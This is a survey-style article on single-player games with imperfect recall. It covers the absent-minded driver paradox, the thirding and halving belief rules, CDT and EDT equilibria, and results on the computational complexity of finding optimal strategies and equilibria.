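# The computational complexity of single-player games with imperfect recall

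## The absent-minded driver and three meanings of a solution, 1997 to 2022

In game theory, a game has imperfect recall if a player may forget earlier actions or information during play. With only one player, the game is a decision problem that may involve chance but has no opponent. Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, and for decades afterwards most game theorists studied only players who forget nothing. The single-player case returned to discussion in 1997 through the example of a driver who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next. The argument over what the driver should do led to three accounts of what it means to solve such a game. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) found that the amount of computation needed to find a solution depends on which account is used.

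A game with imperfect recall can model an organisation as well as a forgetful person, and the mathematics is the same. In this older reading, from a 1957 paper by Isbell, the "player" consists of many agents who share the same interests, act at different moments and cannot keep each other informed. Head office can issue only one simple instruction for all situations that look alike to the agent on the spot.

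### The game

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who sits in a bar planning the way home along a motorway. The second exit leads home, which is worth 4. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and on reaching one the driver will not remember whether another came before it.

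Game theorists draw such a problem as a game tree. At each decision node the player chooses an action, each branch leaving the node is one of those actions, and each end of the tree carries a payoff. The driver's tree has two decision nodes, one per junction, and three ends. Many trees also contain chance nodes, where a random event with fixed probabilities determines the branch, but this one has none. The tree is unusual because both junctions belong to the same information set, a group of decision nodes that the player cannot tell apart. The driver knows the map and recognizes a junction on reaching it, but has to apply a single rule to both.

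A player has perfect recall if, at any two decision points in the same information set, the player has passed through the same information sets and taken the same actions in the same order. The driver has imperfect recall because the sequence is "junction" at the first junction and "junction, continue, junction" at the second. Piccione and Rubinstein call this kind of imperfect recall absentmindedness, meaning that one run of the game can pass through the same information set more than once. In a milder kind, a player picks left or right, forgets which, and then has to pick again. This is not absentmindedness, because each of the two information sets comes up only once in a run.

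A pure strategy fixes one action for each information set. The driver has two of them, "always exit" (worth 0) and "always continue" (worth 1), and neither ever leads home. A behavioral strategy instead assigns each information set a probability distribution over actions, and the player draws from it afresh at every visit. Let c be the probability of continuing. The trip then ends at the first exit with probability 1−c, at the second with probability c(1−c), and at the motel with probability c², so the expected payoff is

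U(c) = 4c(1−c) + c² = 4c − 3c².

The slope, 4 − 6c, is zero at c = 2/3, where U = 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each junction yields 5/4, which also beats both pure strategies.

In a single-player game with perfect recall, randomizing never beats the best pure strategy. If no run visits an information set twice, then with the rest of the strategy fixed, the expected payoff is a weighted average of what each action at that set would bring, plus a constant for the runs that miss it. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so always choosing the best action does at least as well as randomizing. Repeating this for every information set gives a pure strategy at least as good as the random one. Piccione and Rubinstein, who credit the result to Isbell, prove that it holds whenever there is no absentmindedness, which covers every game with perfect recall and many without it. The absent-minded driver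 can gain by randomizing because his expected payoff includes the term c(1−c), the probability that he continues at the first intersection and exits at the second. He draws from the same distribution both times, and only a random rule can produce two different actions. Picking a pure strategy at random in the bar and then sticking to it would not help, because that only averages the pure strategies' payoffs of 0 and 1. In every game of this type, the expected payoff is a polynomial in the strategy's probabilities, and absentmindedness introduces powers such as c².

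### The paradox

If the driver cannot randomize, the best plan in the bar is to continue at every junction, for a payoff of 1. A driver following this plan will pass both junctions, so on reaching one, the driver considers it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving the motorway there has an expected value of ½·0 + ½·4 = 2, so the driver wants to abandon the plan. Yet nothing has happened to justify the change, since the driver was always certain to reach a junction and has the same preferences as before.

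Randomizing does not make the trouble go away. Under the optimal plan, c = 2/3, the driver reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Over many trips, then, three junction visits in five are visits to the first, and 3/5 seems the right belief to hold on arriving at one. Write α for this belief, and suppose the driver now reconsiders c for the rest of the journey. From the first junction a new c is worth 4c − 3c², and from the second it is worth 4(1−c) + c = 4 − 3c. The quantity to maximize is

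α(4c − 3c²) + (1−α)(4 − 3c),

and its peak is at c = (7α − 3)/(6α), provided that this is not negative. With α = 3/5 the driver now prefers c = 1/3. By this reckoning the switch raises the expected payoff from 8/5 to 9/5. Judged from the bar it lowers it from 4/3 to 1.

The answer returns to 2/3 only if α = 1, and Piccione and Rubinstein found it unreasonable for the driver to be certain of being at the first junction. They also looked for a plan that the driver would not want to change after re-examining it in this sense. The only such plan is to exit with probability 5/9, which is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, when evaluated from the bar. They described the conflict as one between two principles that both sound minimal. The first is that a person who has chosen an optimal plan need not check it again unless information or preferences change. The second is that a person should maximize expected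 payoff at every point, given what they believe there.

The calculation at the junction, though, applies the new c to both junctions while keeping the belief at 3/5, which was derived from the old c. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 everywhere would be at the first junction on three visits out of four. So the driver treats the choice as covering the whole trip when calculating payoffs, but as changing nothing elsewhere when forming beliefs. Both ways of removing the conflict begin by dropping one of these two assumptions.

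### Two belief rules and two decision theories

A player at an information set needs a rule for forming beliefs about where they are in the game, and an assumption about what their current choice implies about their choices at other visits to that set. Tewolde and colleagues describe two options for each.

Generalized thirding (GT) weights each decision point by how often the player reaches it. Let P(h) be the probability that a run of the game reaches node h under the player's strategy, and let Fr(I) be the sum of P(h) over all nodes in the information set I, in other words the expected number of visits to I. Then for each node h in I

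P_GT(h | I) = P(h) / Fr(I).

For the driver with c = 2/3, Fr(I) = 1 + 2/3 = 5/3, so the first junction gets a belief of 1 ÷ 5/3 = 3/5, the value used above.

Generalized double halving (GDH) weights whole runs of the game. Let P(z) be the probability of the complete run z, and P(I) the probability of visiting I at least once. For each run z that passes through I

P_GDH(z | I) = P(z) / P(I),

and all other runs get probability zero. How often a run visits I makes no difference. Piccione and Rubinstein had already defined both rules in 1997, under the names "consistency" and "Z-consistency", and declined to say which was right.

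The later names come from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which experimenters wake a sleeper once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. The sleeper never remembers an earlier waking, and at each one is asked how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Thirders answer 1/3, because one waking in three follows heads, and halvers answer 1/2, because the coin lands heads in half of all runs.

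The decision theories come mostly from philosophy. Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an action by what the agent should expect given that they take it, while causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the action brings about. The two disagree in Newcomb's problem, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) use to introduce them in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if, and only if, it predicted that the agent would take only that box and leave behind a visible $1,000. EDT recommends taking only the closed box. CDT recommends taking the visible $1,000 as well, since the choice can't change what is in the box. In the absent-minded driver problem, the other junction corresponds to the closed box. When considering a new rule, an EDT driver assumes that it applies at every visit, past and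 future, while a CDT driver assumes that it applies only at the current visit and that the old rule holds at all others.

Combining CDT with GT removes the conflict. The driver plans to continue with probability c = 2/3 and, on reaching a junction, believes with probability 3/5 that it is the first. Exiting has an expected payoff of 3/5·0 + 2/5·4 = 8/5. If the driver continues from the first junction and then follows the plan at the second, the expected payoff is 1/3·4 + 2/3·1 = 2. Continuing from the second junction leads to the motel, for a payoff of 1. The expected payoff of continuing is therefore 3/5·2 + 2/5·1 = 8/5, the same as for exiting, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

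Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) took this line in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, their reply to Piccione and Rubinstein. Their driver controls only the action at the present junction and takes behavior at the other as given. They concluded that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ, but that there is no inconsistency. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a short companion piece, restates that whatever is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage. The 8/5 calculation already appears in Piccione and Rubinstein's original article, in a part for which they thank Aumann and Roger Myerson. Piccione and Rubinstein called the approach "modified multiself", because it treats the driver at each junction as a separate self, and they considered it one reasonable way of reasoning among others. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their response to the replies, they classified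 the proposed resolutions but did not withdraw the puzzle.

Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* runs the same calculation for any planned probability q of continuing, with weights 1/(1+q) and q/(1+q) on the two junctions. Exiting is then worth 4q/(1+q) and continuing (4 − 2q)/(1+q), which are equal only at q = 2/3. If q is higher, the driver will want to exit, and if it is lower, the driver will want to continue, so no other plan is stable. A CDT driver who may not randomize therefore has no stable plan.

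EDT with GDH also gives 2/3, with a shorter calculation. Every trip passes at least one junction, so P(I) = 1 and the driver's beliefs about complete trips are the probabilities of those trips. If the driver considers a new c and assumes it applies at both junctions, those probabilities become 1−c, c(1−c) and c². The expected payoff is 4c(1−c) + c², which is the planner's formula and is maximized at c = 2/3.

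Both results fail if CDT is paired with GDH and EDT with GT. GDH alone does not determine how likely the driver is to be at each junction, but one can split each run's probability evenly over its visits, as Piccione and Rubinstein did. At c = 2/3, the first junction then gets probability 1/3 + ½·2/3 = 2/3. A CDT driver with that belief values exiting at 4/3 and continuing at 5/3, and so abandons the optimal plan. An EDT driver who uses GT and recalculates the belief for each c maximizes (8c − 6c²)/(1+c) and settles on c ≈ 0.53. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The absent minded driver* worked out this last case and noticed the error, which is that trips that reach both junctions are counted twice even though the driver receives their payoff only once.

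Piccione and Rubinstein gave another reason to be careful with halving. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the player will face one decision or two, and at each decision someone offers a bet that wins $1.10 if this is the one-decision branch and loses $1 otherwise. A halver who treats each bet separately gives the branches even odds and accepts every time, gaining $1.10 half the time and losing $2 the other half. A halver who reasons evidentially compares always accepting with always refusing, sees that accepting loses money on average, and refuses. Conitzer, in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, found more generally that in games whose payoffs add up over awakenings, thirders who follow CDT maximize the payoff expected at the outset, while halvers who follow CDT sometimes do not. The example is therefore evidence about combinations of a belief and a decision theory,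 and does not settle which belief is correct.

### Three solutions, one inside the other

The planner in the bar and the two consistent drivers on the road each supply a definition.

A strategy is *ex-ante optimal* if no other strategy has a higher expected payoff as judged before the game starts. It is an *EDT equilibrium* if, at any information set the strategy can reach, the player gains nothing by changing the behavior there at every visit, with GDH as the belief rule. It is a *CDT equilibrium* if the player gains nothing by deviating only at the present decision point, with GT as the belief rule. Both equilibrium notions hold behavior at other information sets fixed, on the view that a player deciding at one information set has no control over what they do at another. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) extended CDT equilibrium to games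 with several players and showed that one always exists. Without absentmindedness, each information set is visited at most once, so the two equilibrium notions coincide.

Computational complexity gives a reason to study equilibria even if the driver should simply work out the best plan and stick to it. The LessWrong post argues for doing so, against Aumann and colleagues, and Piccione and Rubinstein themselves called commitment to the optimal plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". But the best plan may be too hard for any practical algorithm to find, while an equilibrium is a weaker target that might be feasible to compute.

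Building on Piccione and Rubinstein, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed in a 2022 working paper that every ex-ante optimal strategy is an EDT equilibrium and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. Ex-ante optimality is therefore the strongest of the three conditions, and CDT equilibrium the weakest.

The first half follows almost immediately. Changing behavior at every visit to one information set produces another complete strategy, which the planner could have chosen at the start. The change cannot affect the probability of reaching that information set at least once, so any change that looks better there also looks better from the start. If the original strategy is optimal from the start, the player therefore has no reason to change it at the information set.

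For the second half, suppose that a one-off switch to some action would pay. Now shift a small amount of probability, ε, towards that action at every visit. The chance that the shift alters two draws in the same run is of order ε², so for small ε it acts like a scattering of isolated switches, and it changes the payoff by about ε · Fr(I) times the gain from one of them. That is positive. A profitable causal deviation therefore always brings a profitable evidential one with it, and a strategy that rules out the second kind rules out the first. (In the language of calculus, a CDT equilibrium is a point that meets the first-order conditions for a maximum, known as a KKT point.)

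Neither inclusion holds in reverse. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an EDT equilibrium that is not optimal. A player chooses left or right, forgets the choice, and chooses again. Going right twice pays 2, going left twice pays 1, and a mismatch pays 0. "Left, left" is an equilibrium because changing either choice alone would produce a mismatch. This remains true however large the payoff for going right twice, so an equilibrium can fall short of the optimum by any amount.

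To separate the two equilibrium notions takes absentmindedness, and the same paper has a driver with three indistinguishable junctions. The only payoff is 6, for continuing twice and then exiting, so that

U(c) = 6c²(1−c).

The optimum is again c = 2/3, now worth 6 · 4/9 · 1/3 = 8/9. A driver who always exits earns 0 and only ever sees the first junction. Continuing once would lead to the second junction, where the driver would follow the old rule and exit for 0. A single deviation therefore gains nothing, so "always exit" is a CDT equilibrium. It is not an EDT equilibrium, because switching to a fair coin at every junction would give an expected payoff of 6 · 1/4 · 1/2 = 3/4. Near c = 0 the payoff grows like 6c², which has slope zero at c = 0, so a test for first-order gains does not detect the improvement. In a game with a single information set, like this one, an EDT equilibrium is always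 ex-ante optimal, because changing the rule at every visit amounts to choosing a new strategy. In the original two-junction game all three solutions agree on 2/3, which may be part of why the difference between them was easy to overlook in 1997.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, which here is the size of the game tree plus the number of digits needed to write down its payoffs and chance probabilities. The answer to a decision problem is yes or no ("is there a strategy worth at least t?"), while the answer to a search problem is the strategy itself. The class NP contains the decision problems whose yes-answers can be checked in polynomial time given the right evidence. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists unless P = NP, which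 few computer scientists expect. With perfect recall, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an optimal strategy. With imperfect recall, every optimal strategy is an EDT equilibrium and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium, so finding an optimal strategy is at least as hard as finding an EDT equilibrium, which is at least as hard as finding a CDT equilibrium.

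## Finding the best strategy: hardness results since 1992

In 1992, five years before the absent-minded driver appeared in print, Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can find an optimal strategy for any single-player game with perfect recall. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard if the player may forget. Their hardness result concerns deciding whether some strategy in a given game has an expected payoff of at least a given target. Finding an optimal strategy is at least as hard as this decision problem. A fast algorithm for the decision problem could also be used to compute the best achievable payoff to any number of digits, by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

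Perfect recall helps because the player reaches every node of an information set by the same sequence of their own actions, so the relative likelihood of those nodes depends only on chance. An algorithm can therefore start with the last decisions in the tree, find the best action for each, and work backwards. Under imperfect recall, the relative likelihood also depends on the player's behavior at other information sets. The best behavior at those sets may in turn depend on what the player does at this one, so there is no decision the algorithm can solve first.

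### Every polynomial is a game

Every game of this kind has a payoff polynomial, such as the driver's 4c − 3c². In *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020), Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan proved the converse, that every polynomial is the expected payoff of some single-player game. They came to the subject through the card game bridge. Two bridge partners share a payoff but can't freely tell each other what they hold, so the pair behaves like one player with imperfect recall.

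Their example is the polynomial

3x² + 5xy − 8y² − 1.

The game has two information sets, X and Y, each with the actions "left" and "right". The player goes left with probability x at X and y at Y. Chance first picks one of the four terms, each with probability 1/4, and the player must then go left once for each variable factor in that term to receive its payoff. For 3x², the player visits X twice, and going left both times gives a payoff of 12. For 5xy, the player visits X and then Y, and going left at both gives a payoff of 20. For −8y², the player visits Y twice, and going left both times gives a payoff of −32. Going right at any point ends the game with a payoff of 0. The constant −1 has no variable factors, so the game ends immediately with a payoff of −4.

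Each of these payoffs is four times the coefficient of its term, which cancels the 1/4 from the chance move. For instance, the first term contributes ¼ · x² · 12 = 3x². The player would like to go left at Y for the 5xy term and right for the −8y² term, but must use the same probability at Y for both. The best strategy always goes left at X and goes left at Y with probability 5/16, for an expected payoff of about 2.78.

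The tree needs only one decision node per factor, six in this case, so a small polynomial gives a small game. In 2023 Tewolde and colleagues described the same construction for information sets with any number of actions. The probabilities at each set are non-negative and add up to 1, and the space of all such distributions is called a simplex. Solving a single-player game with imperfect recall is therefore the same problem as maximizing a polynomial over a product of simplices, so hardness results for either problem carry over to the other.

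### Hardness without absentmindedness

Imperfect recall makes the problem hard even without absentmindedness. Tewolde and colleagues prove this by a reduction from 3SAT, which is known to be NP-hard. They translate each 3SAT instance into a game, so a fast algorithm for games would also solve 3SAT. An instance is a list of clauses about true-or-false variables, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", which fails only if x₁ is false, x₂ is true and x₃ is false. The question is whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true.

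The corresponding game has one information set per variable, with the actions "true" and "false". Chance picks one of the n clauses, each with probability 1/n. In that clause's subtree, the player visits the information sets of its three variables in turn and chooses a value at each. The payoff is 1 if the three choices make the clause true and 0 otherwise.

When the player reaches the information set for x₃, they know only that x₃ needs a value. They don't know which clause chance picked, and they have forgotten which variables came before and what values they chose. A pure strategy therefore gives x₃ the same value in every clause that contains it, so the strategy amounts to an assignment of truth values. Its expected payoff is the share of clauses that the assignment makes true.

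Let the target be t = 1. If some assignment makes every clause true, playing it gives a payoff of 1. Conversely, if a strategy, possibly a random one, has an expected payoff of 1, then every end of the tree it can reach must have a payoff of 1. We can then pick, at each information set, any one action the strategy sometimes takes, and these choices form an assignment that makes every clause true. An algorithm that decides whether the target is achievable would therefore solve 3SAT.

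Without absentmindedness, some pure strategy is optimal, so the difficulty lies in choosing among pure strategies rather than in fine-tuning probabilities. With 50 variables there are 2⁵⁰ pure strategies, and a value that satisfies one clause may leave another unsatisfied. The problem is in NP because a pure strategy is short evidence for a yes-answer: its payoff is easy to compute and compare with t. Gimbert and colleagues accordingly list single-player games without absentmindedness as NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP.

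Finding the best strategy is hard even when the player makes only two decisions in a row. A second reduction in the 2023 paper uses a game with a chance move followed by two decisions with three actions each. Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern had shown in 2001 that two players with a common payoff face an NP-hard problem if each sees only part of what chance has drawn. The reduction builds on this result by merging the two players into one with imperfect recall.

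Approximating the best payoff is also hard. A player who tosses a fair coin at every information set makes each clause true with probability 7/8, because only one of the eight combinations of values fails. In 2001 Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true together from formulas in which no assignment makes much more than 7/8 of them true. This result carries over to the game because the payoff is the share of true clauses. Tewolde and colleagues noted in 2024 that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish a best payoff of at least t from one of at most t − ε, for any constant ε below 1/8. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a payoff noticeably above that of coin tossing, even in games of this type that have a perfect strategy.

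### One information set is enough

If the player is absent-minded, the problem is hard even with a single information set. One such game is played on a graph, a set of vertices with edges connecting some pairs of them. The player names a vertex, forgets having done so, and names a vertex again. The payoff is 1 if an edge connects the two and 0 otherwise. A pure strategy names the same vertex both times, so its payoff is 0. If the player names each vertex i with probability xᵢ, the expected payoff is the sum of 2xᵢxⱼ over all edges {i, j}.

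Suppose edges connect A, B and C to one another, and a fourth vertex, D, has an edge only to C. Choosing evenly between C and D is worth 1/2, and so is choosing evenly among all four. Choosing evenly among A, B and C is worth 2/3, the probability that the second name differs from the first, and no strategy does better.

A clique is a set of vertices that are all neighbors of one another. A theorem that Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus published in 1965 implies that the best payoff is 1 − 1/k, where k is the size of the largest clique. If two vertices have no edge between them, moving probability from one to the other changes the payoff at a constant rate, so the player can move all of it to one of the two without lowering the payoff. Repeating this leaves a strategy that names only members of a clique. The player then wins unless both names are the same, which is least likely when all members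 of the clique have equal probability.

Finding the size of the largest clique is NP-hard, so finding the best payoff in this game is NP-hard too. For any ε, a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) finds a solution that falls short of the best value by at most ε times the range between the lowest and highest values, in time polynomial in the input size and in 1/ε. The payoffs for largest cliques of size k and k + 1 differ by 1/(k(k+1)), which is more than 1/n² in a graph with n vertices, so an FPTAS with ε = 1/n² would find the size of the largest clique exactly.

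The 2023 theorem of Tewolde and colleagues covers games with one information set and a depth of 3 (a chance move and two decisions). For these games, deciding whether a target is achievable is NP-hard, and there is no FPTAS unless NP = ZPP. The class ZPP contains the problems that a randomized algorithm can solve without error in polynomial expected time, and few computer scientists expect it to equal NP. Both parts of the theorem rest on results about quadratic polynomials over a simplex, which Etienne de Klerk surveyed in 2008.

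The graph game has no chance nodes, but the 3SAT game needs one to pick the clause. In 2024 Tewolde and colleagues proved that their hardness results hold even without chance nodes. They first combine all chance moves into a single one at the root, then replace it with an information set at which the player is absent-minded. For example, to replace a fair coin flip between two subgames with positive payoffs, the player can choose heads or tails, forget having chosen, and choose again. Heads then tails leads to one subgame, tails then heads leads to the other, and two matching choices end the game with a payoff of 0. If p is the probability of heads, each subgame begins with probability p(1−p), so the two are always equally likely. The player does best with p = 1/2, whatever happens later. More complicated chance moves require more visits to the new information set, but the number of visits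 grows only logarithmically with the size of the tree.

### Exact answers and the existential theory of the reals

With absentmindedness, it is unclear whether the exact problem belongs to NP. The obvious evidence for a yes-answer is the strategy, but it may be impossible to write the strategy down exactly. Tewolde and colleagues give a game with a single information set and the payoff

p(x) = x + x² − (16/3)x⁶.

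The slope, 1 + 2x − 32x⁵, is zero only at x ≈ 0.58365. This is the optimal strategy, the only EDT equilibrium and the only CDT equilibrium. Substituting z = 2x gives z⁵ − z − 1 = 0. Its real solution cannot be expressed with arithmetic and roots of any order, even though all the payoffs and chance probabilities in the game are simple fractions.

Rounding may not give short evidence either, because the answer to the exact question can depend on extremely small numbers. Gimbert and colleagues use a chain of equations, y₀ = y₁², y₁ = y₂² and so on, that ends with a variable equal to 1/2. After ten squarings y₀ is 2⁻¹⁰²⁴, and each further equation doubles the number of binary digits needed to write y₀.

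The right class for the exact problem is the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ). It contains every decision problem that a polynomial-time algorithm can translate into the form "does this system of polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution?" Games fit this form directly. For the driver, the question is whether some real number c satisfies 0 ≤ c ≤ 1 and 4c − 3c² ≥ t.

Gimbert and colleagues showed that the problem is also ∃ℝ-hard, and therefore complete for the class. They start from a system of quadratic equations Q₁ = 0, Q₂ = 0 and so on, with every variable between 0 and 1. Deciding whether such a system has a solution is ∃ℝ-hard. Now consider the polynomial

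F = −(Q₁² + Q₂² + …).

F is never positive, and it equals zero exactly where all the equations hold. The spelling construction turns F into a game in which some strategy earns at least 0 if and only if the system has a solution. Squaring a quadratic gives terms of degree four, so no run visits an information set more than four times.

In their survey *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024) place ∃ℝ between NP and PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody has ruled out that ∃ℝ equals NP, though they report that researchers usually consider this unlikely. Another ∃ℝ-complete problem is finding the smallest number of guards who can together see every point of an art gallery, where the guards' coordinates may be arbitrary real numbers.

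Allowing a small error puts the game problem back in NP. The payoff polynomial can't change arbitrarily fast, so rounding each probability to enough digits lowers the payoff by less than any given ε, and the rounded strategy can serve as evidence. Tewolde and colleagues state that distinguishing a best payoff of at least t from one of at most t − ε is NP-complete, even if ε is exponentially small.

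### What forgetting costs

Forgetting also lowers the best achievable payoff. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, define the value of recall as the best payoff with perfect recall divided by the best payoff without it, for games with no negative payoffs. To obtain the version with perfect recall, they split each information set just enough to distinguish the player's own earlier information sets and actions, without revealing anything new about chance. In one of their examples, the best payoff is 2/3 with imperfect recall and 3/2 with perfect recall, so the value of recall is 9/4. A player who could also see the outcome of the chance move would earn 2, but the value of recall excludes this extra gain because it comes from new information.

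A driver with perfect recall would earn 4, while the absent-minded driver can earn at most 4/3 on average, so the value of recall in that game is 3.

Berker and colleagues trace the loss to two features of a game, absentmindedness and chance nodes. If a game has neither, the value of recall is 1. The player can pick the end with the highest payoff and fix the actions that lead there, and since no information set comes up twice on the way, these choices never conflict. (This also makes such games easy to solve, which is why the removal of chance nodes has to introduce absentmindedness.)

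For games with absentmindedness but no chance nodes, the value of recall is at most 1/α, where α is the highest probability with which a forgetful player can reach the end that pays most. To reach home, the driver must continue once and exit once, using the same probabilities both times. The best chance of that is ½ · ½ = 1/4, which gives a bound of 4. The true value is lower because the driver also earns something at the motel. In the worst case the bound is exact. If a player has to go left n/2 times and then right n/2 times to earn 1, and forgets after every step, the best strategy is to flip a fair coin at each step. This succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, while a player with perfect recall always earns 1, so the value of recall is 2ⁿ.

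Forgetting is less harmful in games with chance nodes but no absentmindedness. The value of recall is then at most the largest branching factor of any chance node, which is the number of its outcomes if no further chance nodes follow. Suppose chance draws one of n symbols, and the player sees it, names it, forgets it and must name it again to earn 1. A player with perfect recall always succeeds, while one who forgets succeeds with probability 1/n. If a game has both chance nodes and absentmindedness, the value of recall is at most the largest branching factor times the largest value of 1/α over all ends of the tree.

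Under optimal play, the value of recall is never below 1, because a player can always ignore a memory. Under equilibrium play, it can be. In one of the paper's examples, the only equilibrium without recall gives a utility of 1, but adding recall creates a second equilibrium with a utility close to 0. In this second equilibrium, the player avoids a good branch because they plan to play badly there, and they never reach the point where that plan would look bad.

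The bounds are useful partly because the exact ratio is hard to compute. Berker and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard even in single-player games and that there is no FPTAS unless NP = ZPP. If the ratio compares worst equilibria instead of optimal strategies, approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard. They also consider a designer who can add only a little memory, by splitting information sets k times. Choosing the splits that most increase the best payoff is NP-hard, even if the designer can instantly look up the optimal payoff of any single-player game.

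## Finding an equilibrium: the results of 2023 and 2024

An equilibrium has to meet weaker conditions than the best strategy, so it may be easier to find. In 2023 Tewolde and colleagues proved that a game's CDT equilibria are exactly the KKT points of its expected-payoff polynomial, which are the points that meet the first-order conditions for a maximum. Finding a CDT equilibrium is therefore a standard calculus problem, and computer scientists had recently worked out how hard that problem is.

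### Slopes and single deviations

The proof uses an identity that goes back to Piccione and Rubinstein. For an action a at an information set I,

slope of U in the probability of a = Fr(I) × (expected payoff of choosing a once),

where Fr(I) is the expected number of visits to I, and the payoff on the right is the one that a CDT player with GT beliefs calculates. A slight increase in the probability of a takes effect at every node of I. At each node it contributes the probability of reaching that node times the payoff that follows from choosing a there. GT beliefs are the same reach probabilities divided by Fr(I), so multiplying by Fr(I) restores the sum.

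For the absent-minded driver, let e be the probability of exiting, so that U = 4ce + c². At c = 2/3 and e = 1/3, the slope in e is 4c = 8/3, and the slope in c is 4e + 2c = 8/3. The driver visits 5/3 junctions per trip on average, and choosing either action at a single visit has an expected payoff of 8/5. The product, 5/3 × 8/5 = 8/3, equals both slopes.

The probabilities at an information set must add up to 1, so the player can raise one only by lowering another, and only the differences between slopes matter. At a KKT point, all actions the player uses at an information set have the same slope, and no unused action has a higher one. Since every slope at that set contains the same factor Fr(I), this means that no single switch to another action increases expected utility, which is the definition of a CDT equilibrium. If the strategy never reaches the set, all slopes there are zero and both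 conditions hold automatically.

At an EDT equilibrium, changing the probabilities at any one information set, while holding those at all other sets fixed, cannot increase U. If a separate player controlled each information set and all of them received the same payoff, an EDT equilibrium would be a Nash equilibrium among these players, meaning that none of them could gain by changing strategy alone.

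The running example of the 2023 paper separates all three solutions. At the first information set the player chooses L, C or R, and after L must choose there again. At the second the player chooses X or Y. The run L, R, X pays 5, the run R, Y pays 1, and every other run pays 0. With each letter standing for the probability of that action,

U = 5·L·R·X + R·Y.

The strategy (C, X) earns 0 and is a CDT equilibrium, because no single switch at the first information set earns more. After a switch to L, the player returns to that information set and plays C as before. A switch to R leads to X, which pays nothing after R alone. However, (C, X) is not an EDT equilibrium, because tossing a fair coin between L and R at every visit earns 5 · ½ · ½ = 5/4. It is not even a local maximum, because moving a small probability ε from C to an even mixture of L and R earns 5ε²/4.

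The strategy (R, Y) is an EDT equilibrium worth 1. If the player always chooses Y, U equals R, so always choosing R is best, and if the player always chooses R, U equals Y, so always choosing Y is best. The optimum, worth 5/4, is to toss a coin between L and R and then choose X, but the player has to change both rules at once to reach it from (R, Y).

### Problems that always have a solution

Every single-player game has an optimal strategy, and therefore an EDT equilibrium and a CDT equilibrium. NP-hardness is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to find a CDT equilibrium. Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou showed in 1991 that a search problem cannot be NP-hard if a solution always exists and is easy to check, unless NP equals co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. Complexity theorists instead classify such problems by the argument that proves a solution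 exists.

For problems in the class PLS (polynomial local search), step-by-step improvement guarantees that a solution exists. Each problem has a finite but usually enormous set of candidates, each with a score and some neighbors. An algorithm can quickly find a first candidate, compute any candidate's score, and either find a better neighbor or confirm that there is none. The search must end because the set is finite and the score improves with every move, but it may take exponentially many steps.

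PPAD covers problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist by a fixed-point theorem, such as the one John Nash used to show that every ordinary finite game has an equilibrium. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. CLS (continuous local search) covers step-by-step improvement over a continuous region, such as the space of all behavioral strategies. John Fearnley and colleagues proved in 2021 that CLS consists of exactly the problems in both PLS and PPAD, and that finding KKT points is CLS-complete. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for the complete problems of PLS, PPAD or CLS.

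### How hard a CDT equilibrium is to find

Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023 that finding a CDT equilibrium is CLS-hard at inverse-exponential precision. The input includes the allowed error, written in binary, so an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ adds about a hundred binary digits to the input. The problem remains CLS-hard for trees of depth 6 with two actions per information set, for trees of depth 6 without absentmindedness, and for trees of depth 5 with a single information set and no chance nodes.

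The result without absentmindedness builds on *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2020), which proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is CLS-complete even when all players share one payoff and this payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on only five players. (This is Aviad Rubinstein, not the Ariel Rubinstein of the absent-minded driver.) Such a game becomes a single-player game with one information set per original player. Chance picks one of the terms, the player visits the five information sets that belong to it, and the payoff depends on the five choices. One chance move and five decisions give a depth of 6. The player cannot tell which term chance picked, so they must use the same strategy at an information set for every term, just as each original player has one strategy.

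The 2023 paper established membership in CLS only for games in which, whatever the strategy, every information set is either never visited or visited with at least a known minimum frequency. It needed this condition because it measured error from the *de se* perspective, in which the player asks how much a deviation would gain from the present situation onwards. By the identity above, this gain equals a difference in slopes divided by Fr(I), so a tiny error in the slopes becomes a large error in the gain if the player almost never visits I.

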